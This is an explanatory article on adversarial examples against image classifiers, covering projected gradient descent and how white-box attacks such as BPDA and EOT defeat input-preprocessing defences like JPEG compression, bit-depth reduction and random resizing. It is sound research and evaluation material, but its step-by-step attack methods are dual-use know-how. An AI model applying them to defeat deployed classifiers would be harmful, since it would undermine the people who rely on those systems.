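# Input preprocessing defences against adversarial examples, and the white-box attacks that break them

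## Adversarial examples, attacks and the idea of cleaning the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-studied cases are photographs. An image classifier labels the original correctly but gives the altered copy a wrong label, even though a person sees little or no difference between them. An input preprocessing defence tries to undo the change before classification by compressing the picture, transforming it at random, or having a second model rebuild it. Researchers have proposed many of these defences, partly because they are easy to add to an existing classifier. Most of those that other researchers later attacked thoroughly had only made adversarial examples harder to find with the usual search method, which follows the gradient of the classifier's error, and had not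 removed them.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its true label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke six of nine recent defences completely and a seventh in part. They define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to x under some distance measure and that f labels wrongly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the three common measures: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that the attacker may change the image under the chosen measure.

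The most common budget is an L∞ budget of 8/255. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and programs usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker move each number up or down by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Such a change is hard to see, but the attacker may change every number at once, and even the small images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, contain 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

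Researchers set such a budget on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, which is true for most images but not all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels.

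An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters a good deal on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack may only change the label from German shepherd to Doberman. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the ImageNet defences with randomly chosen targets. Showing that untargeted attacks fail is harder for a defender than showing that targeted attacks fail.

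Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly after an attack alters each image within the budget.

### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who has the classifier can treat the search for x′ as an optimisation problem. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss ℓ, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 numbers increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these rates in one backward pass.

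The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Near x the loss is roughly linear, so a change δ adds about Σ gᵢδᵢ to it, where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th number in x. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, giving ε Σ|gᵢ|. An invisible change can therefore raise the loss a lot, because thousands of tiny contributions all increase it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against relying on this attack alone, since its inventors meant it to demonstrate how linearly networks behave, not to test defences seriously.

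The linear picture breaks down away from x, and so the standard attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name is conventional, though here the attacker climbs the loss):

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
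2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any number that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge, and any number outside the legal range back into it.
5. Repeat, and stop when f gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

If every step of 2/255 raises a red value that starts at 120, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. In a targeted attack, the loss instead measures the distance from the chosen label, and the sign of the step flips. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

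PGD uses only that gradient to choose each step. If the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero and the image never changes. If the gradient is mostly noise, successive steps undo each other and the image wanders. If the gradient is accurate nearby but misleading further out, the search can get stuck at a local maximum. In each case PGD returns an image that f classifies correctly, even though an adversarial example may exist well within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, and use the term obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence causes it.

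### What a failed attack shows

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Testing every change is impossible because a single CIFAR-10 image, with 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 numbers, has about 10^3780 permitted variants. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attack is far more informative because it searches for errors deliberately, but it can still miss some. Robust accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can lower that bound but not raise it.

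Attacks should therefore be pooled image by image, with an image counted as robust only if every attack on it fails. If one attack breaks 40% of the images and another breaks a different 40%, robust accuracy is 60% against each attack alone but only 20% against both. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defences this way. They also note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

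In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks that needs no tuning, and showed that published robustness figures can be far too high. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when they ran it on 49 deterministic defences, measured robust accuracy fell below the originally reported value in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight, even though AutoAttack was not designed around any of those defences.

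### Adversarial training

The defence against which researchers measure all others changes the classifier itself. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

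The inner maximisation is an attack that looks for the change δ within the budget that most raises the loss at the current weights. In practice, PGD finds an approximate solution. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. Because this changes the weights, the old adversarial examples are out of date and the next batch needs new ones. With ten PGD steps per batch, training requires roughly eleven times as many gradient computations as usual.

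The inner attack used in adversarial training must be strong. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* explains that if it is too weak, the network can learn a gradient that points the wrong way close to each image, without changing anything further out. Training against a properly iterated attack makes the network much more robust. Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and they could not invalidate its designers' claims.

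Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that getting close to that level would take an impractical amount of compute. A defence that needed less compute and gave up less accuracy would be useful.

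### Cleaning the input

A preprocessing defence puts a function g in front of an unchanged classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). g should barely change a clean image x, so that g(x) ≈ x and the classifier stays accurate. Given an attacked image x + δ, g should remove whatever makes the attack work. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) formulates the goal as f(g(x + δ)) = f(x), which allows g(x + δ) to differ from x.

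Whoever runs a classifier can add g without retraining anything, and the same g will work for any classifier that takes the same kind of image. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add that a purifier, a generative model that rebuilds the input as a likely clean image, might handle unfamiliar attacks because it makes no assumption about the attack. They contrast this with adversarial training, which mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training.

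The proposals fall into four families, with some overlap.

- Compression and quantisation discard fine detail, on the theory that the perturbation lives there; JPEG compression and cutting the number of colour levels are the usual examples.
- Random transforms resize, crop, pad or add noise to the image differently each time, so that a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions no longer lines up.
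- Learned denoisers are networks that somebody has trained to map perturbed images back towards clean ones.
- Generative reconstruction uses a model of what natural images look like to replace the input with a similar but more probable picture; Nie and colleagues trace the line from generative adversarial networks and autoregressive models through energy-based models to their own diffusion model.

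Quantisation erases some of an adversarial perturbation and magnifies the rest. Reducing each colour value to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the 0–255 scale. If values are spread evenly, about 56% lie more than eight steps from the nearest rounding boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot change their rounded values. The attacker can push the other 44% across a boundary, and each of those then changes by about 36 steps instead of eight. Which effect is larger depends on whether the attacker accounted for the rounding when choosing the perturbation.

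Early results were encouraging. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested defences against four attacks that nearly always succeeded against an undefended ImageNet classifier. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked image restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%, compared with an expected maximum of 76%. Two more elaborate transformations gave 30–40% with the classifier unchanged. They did better after the classifier was trained on transformed images, but this training loses some of the convenience of preprocessing. Guo and colleagues wanted the transformation g to be complex, non-differentiable and preferably random, so that even an attacker who knew both g and the classifier f would struggle.

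### What the attacker knows

The attackers in that experiment had the classifier's architecture and weights but were unaware of the defence g. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box setting, and Carlini and Wagner call such an attacker "zero-knowledge"; a plainer word is "oblivious". A black-box attacker may well know that a defence is in place but cannot see inside the model. This attacker sends queries and studies the answers, or builds a substitute model and relies on transfer, the common finding that an adversarial example for one network also fools another. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, and lacks only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time.

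Whether a preprocessing defence appears to work can depend entirely on which of these attackers it is tested against. *GateDrain* (2026) studies a system in which a small model on a device handles easy images and passes difficult ones to a server. The attack makes the device pass on everything. Several kinds of preprocessing appeared to protect against 40-step PGD at 8/255 when the attack ignored them. When the researchers optimised the attack through the preprocessing, all twelve settings failed, with at least 99.8% of the images going to the server. *MissClick* (2026), which studies models that choose where to click on a screen, tests preprocessing only against an attack that ignores it. JPEG compression and blurring cut the success of a targeted attack to below 5%, but the paper claims no robustness to attacks that take the preprocessing into account.

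Carlini and colleagues regard success against an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that gives no evidence about later attacks. Their case for white-box testing starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. Designs leak, and attackers can often work them out. White-box robustness also implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet this condition, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who compares actual with expected outputs can subtract it.

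An attacker with full access to f and g may still fail to use that knowledge, for example by running PGD with its default settings, seeing it stall on a zero gradient, and reporting that the system is robust. An evaluation therefore also needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that specific defence after it has been fully specified. Designers do not always manage this against their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvents 13 published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks and failed to break them.

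## How preprocessing hides the gradient

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without "useful gradients". One of its examples replaces the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. A small change to the input usually leaves the same training image closest, so the output does not change and PGD has no gradient to follow. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) applies the term whether or not the defender intended the effect.

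Athalye and colleagues coined the narrower term obfuscated gradients, which excludes masking that a network learns in training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found a clear case of learned masking in an ImageNet network trained against a one-step attack. Its gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but a single step along them achieved only about 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. A preprocessing defence usually leaves f unchanged, so any new masking has to come from g.

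### Why the adversarial examples remain

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 99.9% probability of being an airplane and a 0.1% probability of being a cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts those probabilities slightly, and an attacker can follow the shift towards "cat". If the classifier outputs only the label "airplane", the same change has no visible effect and the gradient is zero. But the classifier still labels as cats all the pictures it did before, including airplanes altered to fool it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) uses this thought experiment to argue that hiding the gradient gives the attacker fewer clues about where the errors are but doesn't remove them.

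The attacker can get those clues elsewhere, for instance by training a smooth substitute model on the defended model's answers and attacking the substitute. Papernot and colleagues tried this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They had trained one network on one-step adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A direct one-step attack with changes of 0.3 fooled it on 10% of images, while examples made on a substitute fooled it on 39%. When they trained with changes of 0.3 instead, both rates fell to about 1%. One would expect this if the larger training changes had corrected the predictions themselves, although both attacks took only a single step. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that a defence remains open to transferred examples if it disrupts the search for wrong predictions without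 correcting them.

Preprocessing is a slightly harder case than the label-only classifier because g changes some predictions. An image that fools f may not fool f(g(x)), so preprocessing does well against oblivious attackers. An attacker who knows about g, however, only needs an x′ within the budget for which g(x′) is an image that f misclassifies. Since g has to leave clean images roughly intact, many of its outputs lie close to x, where an ordinary f makes plenty of errors. A zero gradient is not evidence that g maps every permitted x′ to an image that f classifies correctly, though this is possible in principle.

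### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered if it is nonexistent or incorrect. The chain rule shows how g can cause this:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u\,\ell\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The first factor, J_g, is the Jacobian of g, a table of how fast each output value of g changes with each input value. The second is the gradient of the classifier f alone, evaluated at the cleaned image. If every entry in J_g is zero, the product is zero however vulnerable f is.

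Goodfellow gives a one-line function that does this:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

The function h rounds each value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels. Its graph is a staircase, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps. With c = 255, the levels are those an 8-bit digital image already uses, so h returns any such image unchanged. Putting h in front of a classifier therefore removes none of its adversarial examples among 8-bit images, but PGD gets a zero gradient and never moves from its starting point.

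Coarser rounding does change the image, but the gradient is just as uninformative. Guo and colleagues tested a reduction to 3 bits per colour. On the 0–255 scale, this maps every red value from 120 to 127 to about 109, so the derivative at 120 is zero. At 128, which a budget of 8/255 allows, the output jumps to about 146, but the attacker can't detect this jump from the gradient at 120.

JPEG compression contains the same staircase in the middle of a longer calculation. The encoder converts the colours, applies a discrete cosine transform to rewrite each 8 × 8 block as a mixture of wave patterns, divides the strength d of each pattern by an entry p from a table, and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by p again and reverses the transform. The lossy step is therefore

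$$q(d) = p \cdot \mathrm{round}(d/p)$$

*The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) points out that JPEG's transform and its inverse are matrix multiplications, which have usable derivatives. Only the rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so the gradient through JPEG is also zero almost everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) still treats this as the main obstacle to optimising an image through JPEG.

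*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that rounding functions and the ReLU function, max(0, x), both have a derivative almost everywhere, but a rounding function's derivative is always zero. Calling these functions non-differentiable, as people usually do, is therefore a little misleading. ReLU has no derivative at zero either, yet most image classifiers contain thousands of ReLUs, and these don't hinder PGD.

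Image quilting, from Guo and colleagues, has flat steps for a different reason. It replaces each 5 × 5 patch of the picture with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. The simplest version always takes the most similar patch, so the output stays fixed until a different patch becomes the best match.

A shattered gradient can also be nonzero but wrong. Athalye and colleagues describe a detector that measures an image's distances to its nearest neighbours among clean examples. Those distances are differentiable, but the gradient is computed with the current set of neighbours held fixed. As the attacker changes the image, its neighbours change too, and a direction that looked helpful at the start stops helping.

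### Gradients lost to rounding error

Rounding also happens inside the computer's arithmetic, where nobody put it as a defence. A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each and divides by the total. With two classes, and class 1 the true one, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

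$$\nabla_x\,\ell = p_2\,\nabla_x(z_2 - z_1)$$

If the network is so confident that the computer stores p₂ as zero, the whole gradient is zero.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found this in undefended models trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using scans of 40 × 50 pixels. For one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should then be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, and the result came out as exactly zero. A similar-looking bubble with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to produce a gradient. In a PGD attack on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000.

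That network kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Its accuracy at that budget fell to zero when the attack used the difference between the two logits, which bypasses the softmax. At 8/255, though, the network scored 100% even against the logit-difference attack, so a model with a zero gradient may also be hard to fool within a small budget. A second ResNet-20, trained on ambiguous marks as well, was much more fragile, scoring 30% at 8/255 under the cross-entropy attack and zero under the logit-difference attack.

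Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) had already linked it to differential privacy, a method for protecting training data, so whether Mahmood and colleagues were first depends on whether differential privacy counts as a defence.

The numerical problem was familiar. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, studied a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value. They divided all its logits by a constant, which made PGD far more effective. This division cannot change any label, because the largest logit remains the largest. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations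 for Adversarial Attacks*, show that rounding can also distort nonzero gradients, and propose scaling the logits to keep the error small.

An attacker may have to fix two faults in the same system. For example, stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off neurons at random. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues had to deal with the randomness and also fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

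### Stochastic gradients

A random transform can have an exact, non-zero derivative and still mislead PGD. Take a sideways shift by s pixels, with s drawn afresh each time:

$$g_s(x)_i = x_{i-s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = v_{i+s}$$

Here v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifted image that f receives. The attacker gets v moved back by s pixels. This gradient is correct for the shift just drawn, but the next step of the attack will use a different shift, and so will the defender when classifying the finished image.

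These gradients can largely cancel from one step to the next. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only about 54% of the time. In ten PGD steps, the pixel moves the right way 5.4 times on average and the wrong way 4.6 times, for a net gain of 0.8 steps. The average gradient still has the right sign, but most steps cancel in an attack that uses only one draw per step.

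One defence in the 2018 case study enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 × 331 and places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. When the defence's designers attacked it using a small, fixed selection of these combinations, it still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the chosen combinations, so its perturbations failed on the others.

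### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some purifiers run a long loop, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Differentiating through the loop means multiplying the derivatives of all the passes. If each of T passes simply multiplies its input by a, then

$$g(x) = a^{T}x, \qquad g'(x) = a^{T}$$

After 100 passes, the derivative is about 0.00003 for a = 0.9 and about 13,800 for a = 1.1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinkage alone doesn't affect the attack until the derivative becomes too small for the computer to store. For a = 0.9 in 32-bit arithmetic, that takes about 980 passes. In a real purifier, each pass has a Jacobian that shrinks some directions and stretches others. A few directions can then dominate the product of the Jacobians, and rounding errors in them can be larger than the values in the other directions, which makes the signs of the gradient unreliable.

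PixelDefend, another of the 2018 defences, uses a generative model called a PixelCNN to choose a more probable value for each colour value in the image, one after another. A CIFAR-10 image requires a chain of 3,072 choices. PixelDefend's designers dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole chain, because the gradients would vanish and require too much computation.

Defense-GAN searches for its output instead. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into a picture of a digit, and the defence runs many steps of gradient descent to find the code whose picture is closest to the input:

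$$g(x) = G(z^{*}), \qquad z^{*} = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert$$

Its designers did attack through this loop. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, they fooled the most vulnerable version 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Because an attacker with no limit could draw a different digit, Athalye and colleagues concluded from these low success rates that differentiating through the loop had broken the gradient.

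### The 2018 case study

The ideal g that Guo and colleagues described, "complex, nondifferentiable, and potentially stochastic", closely matches the conditions that produce obfuscated gradients. A non-differentiable step gives a gradient of zero, a random step gives one that suits only a single draw, and a long calculation can corrupt any gradient that remains. Their two most elaborate transformations were both non-differentiable and random. An attacker who backpropagated through them would fail because of the search method, but could still run g forwards on any image and see the output.

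Athalye and colleagues checked how common this was among the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They examined all nine that argued for robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the conditions stated in each paper, they broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly. Depending on the defence, they used a smooth approximation of g on the backward pass (BPDA), averaged over random draws (EOT), or searched over a different variable (reparameterisation).

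| Defence | Input preprocessing? | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Yes | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0%† |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0%† |
| Random resizing and padding | Yes | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Yes | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9%† |
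| Defense-GAN | Yes | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55%‡ |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | No, detects adversarial examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | No, randomises the network itself | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% |
| Adversarial training | No | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | No | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% |

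† The designers also proposed combining the defence with adversarial training. The figure is for the defence alone.

‡ In principle, the defence has 0% accuracy, but the theoretically best attack fails because the defence's search for the closest image is imperfect.

The L2 figures are averages per pixel. Two entries differ from the paper's text, which gives a budget of 0.05 for the input transformations and an accuracy of 16% for cascade adversarial training. The detector's designers had not proposed it as a defence.

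All five preprocessing defences had obfuscated gradients, and only Defense-GAN kept more than 9% accuracy, on the easiest of the three datasets. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, had kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack, and PixelDefend's reported accuracy had been 46%. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues did not choose them because they looked weak. They left out two defences with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks, so the results do not apply to those kinds of claim.

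Newer purifiers can have the same fault. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several that compress and reconstruct an image. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker substituted other gradients for them. Two others, built to produce more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks.

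## Attacking preprocessing that has no usable derivative

When g rounds or compresses an image, an attacker can still compute g(x) and the gradient of f at that point. The chain rule then lacks only a usable Jacobian for g. Athalye and colleagues proposed substituting the Jacobian of a function that behaves roughly like g but has a useful derivative, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

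### Treating the preprocessing as the identity

Because most preprocessing defences keep g(x) close to x, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is a fair approximation to g. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the chain rule reduces to

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_u\,\ell\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attack then runs as follows.

1. Apply the real g to the current image x, giving u = g(x).
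2. Run f on u and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through f alone, which gives the gradient with respect to u.
4. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x, take a PGD step on x, and project back into the budget.
5. Repeat until the real system, f(g(x)), gives a wrong label.

People who train networks with rounding inside them already used this substitution, under the name straight-through estimator.

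A slope of one works better than the true slope of zero because PGD takes steps of finite size, and a rounding function does rise over a large enough distance. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.25 maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so its average slope between them is exactly one. The identity function matches this overall rise, which the true derivative misses because it describes only one flat segment.

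For JPEG, an attacker might prefer to replace only the rounding and differentiate everything else exactly. This turns out to make almost no difference. If C is the matrix for JPEG's transform and P the diagonal matrix of table entries, the Jacobian with the rounding replaced is

$$C^{-1}\,P\,I\,P^{-1}\,C = I$$

A careful attacker still ends up approximating the preprocessing with the identity function, apart from small effects such as clipping and the lower colour resolution that many encoders use.

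### A rounding example

Suppose an "image" is a single number x, and g rounds it to the nearest 0.25. The classifier computes the score 0.62 − g(x) and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. The input is x = 0.60 and the budget is 0.05, so the attacker may use any value from 0.55 to 0.65.

At x = 0.60, g returns 0.50 and the score is 0.12, so the answer is A. Moving x slightly in either direction leaves g(x) at 0.50, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stays at 0.60 however many steps it takes.

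BPDA uses the slope of the score with respect to g(x), which is −1, and multiplies it by the identity's slope of 1. The result is −1, so increasing x should lower the score. With steps of 0.02, the attack goes like this:

| Step | x | g(x) | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | A |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | A |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | −0.13 | B |

The first step achieves nothing visible. The second crosses the rounding boundary at 0.625 and flips the class, with x still inside the budget.

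BPDA cannot succeed where no adversarial example exists. If x had started at 0.55, the attacker could have moved it only as far as 0.60, which still rounds to 0.50, so the defended classifier would have been truly robust at that input.

The wasted first step also shows why BPDA tends to need more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. The 3-bit colour reduction has levels about 36/255 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, a PGD step of 2/255 pushes only about one value in eighteen across a boundary, so most of the output doesn't change. The direction of each step is also slightly wrong, because f's gradient describes small changes to u, while the actual changes are jumps of about 36/255. Athalye and colleagues found that these errors average out over many iterations. An attack that stops as soon as the loss fails to rise could easily stop too early.

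### Other stand-ins, and why the forward pass stays real

The identity cannot stand in for some operations, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into several numbers. In its general form, BPDA works on any layer s that lacks a useful derivative, wherever it sits in the system. The attacker finds a differentiable function s̃ that approximates s, then runs s on the forward pass and uses the Jacobian of s̃ on the backward pass. For the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, a common choice of s̃ is tanh, which rises smoothly between the same values.

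*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives a one-line way to program this:

$$s^{\dagger}(x) = s(x) + \big(\tilde{s}(x) - \overline{\tilde{s}(x)}\big)$$

The bar marks a term that the software treats as a constant when it differentiates. On the forward pass, the two terms in brackets cancel, leaving s(x). On the backward pass, s(x) contributes nothing useful and the barred term contributes zero, leaving the slope of s̃.

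Using s̃ on both the forward and backward passes is simpler to program, but it attacks a different system. If s̃ is the identity, f(g(x)) becomes f(x), and the attacker is running an oblivious attack on the bare classifier, which is the attack these defences withstand best. In the rounding example, the substituted system has the score 0.62 − x, which reaches zero after one step. An attack that stops when the score is no longer positive would return x = 0.62, which the real system still labels A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than using it only on the backward pass, and did not work at all against PixelDefend.

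BPDA also works on a layer inside the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked a defence that runs a small optimisation for every image to find corrections to the network's internal activations. Its designers had argued that differentiating through the optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues ran the optimisation in the forward pass and treated the corrections as constants in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the defence had 34.5% accuracy on images made by attacking the undefended network with 20-step PGD. Using BPDA to attack the defence with the same PGD reduced its accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

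The straight-through gradient can point the wrong way. In an example adapted from *AAC* (2026), a paper on route-finding, a system rounds a number p to r, which is either 0 or 1, and outputs |3r − 1|. At p = 0.4, r is 0 and the output is 1. To raise the output to 2, an attacker should push p past 0.5, so that r becomes 1. But the straight-through gradient uses the slope at r = 0, which is −3, so the attack lowers p and never reaches the better value. Starting from several random points helps, since any start above 0.5 already rounds to 1.

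It also matters which functions the attacker wraps together. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) warns against wrapping each function in a product separately. By the product rule, each factor's slope is multiplied by the other factor's true output. If both outputs are zero, the gradient is zero, even with smooth stand-ins for both slopes. Wrapping the product as a single function avoids this.

For these reasons, a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness, and an attacker who can compute a component's exact gradient should usually do so. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found that, on randomly chosen chains of transformations, BPDA with trained networks as stand-ins was weaker than exact gradients and even weaker than BPDA with the identity. The identity remains popular because it takes little computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based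 Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that attackers use it on diffusion purifiers because backpropagating through the whole model takes so much time and memory.

### The five input transformations

Guo and colleagues tested their five transformations only against oblivious attackers, but they also considered better-informed ones. They argued that a median filter would be a weak defence because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They put most trust in their two elaborate transformations, total variance minimisation and image quilting.

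Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixels at random. It then finds an image that fits the rest while varying as little as possible between neighbouring pixels, so fine-grained noise tends to disappear. The random form of quilting picks each clean patch from the ten closest matches, then joins it to its neighbours along the least noticeable line.

Athalye and colleagues chose an attack to suit each obstacle. When the transformation was random, they used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws of the transformation.

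| Transformation | Setting in Guo and colleagues' tests | Obstacle | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Average over 30 random crops | Randomness | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | 3 bits per colour | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 out of 100 | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | Half the pixel values dropped | Randomness and no usable derivative | EOT and BPDA |
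| Image quilting | One of ten nearest patches | Randomness and no usable derivative | EOT and BPDA |

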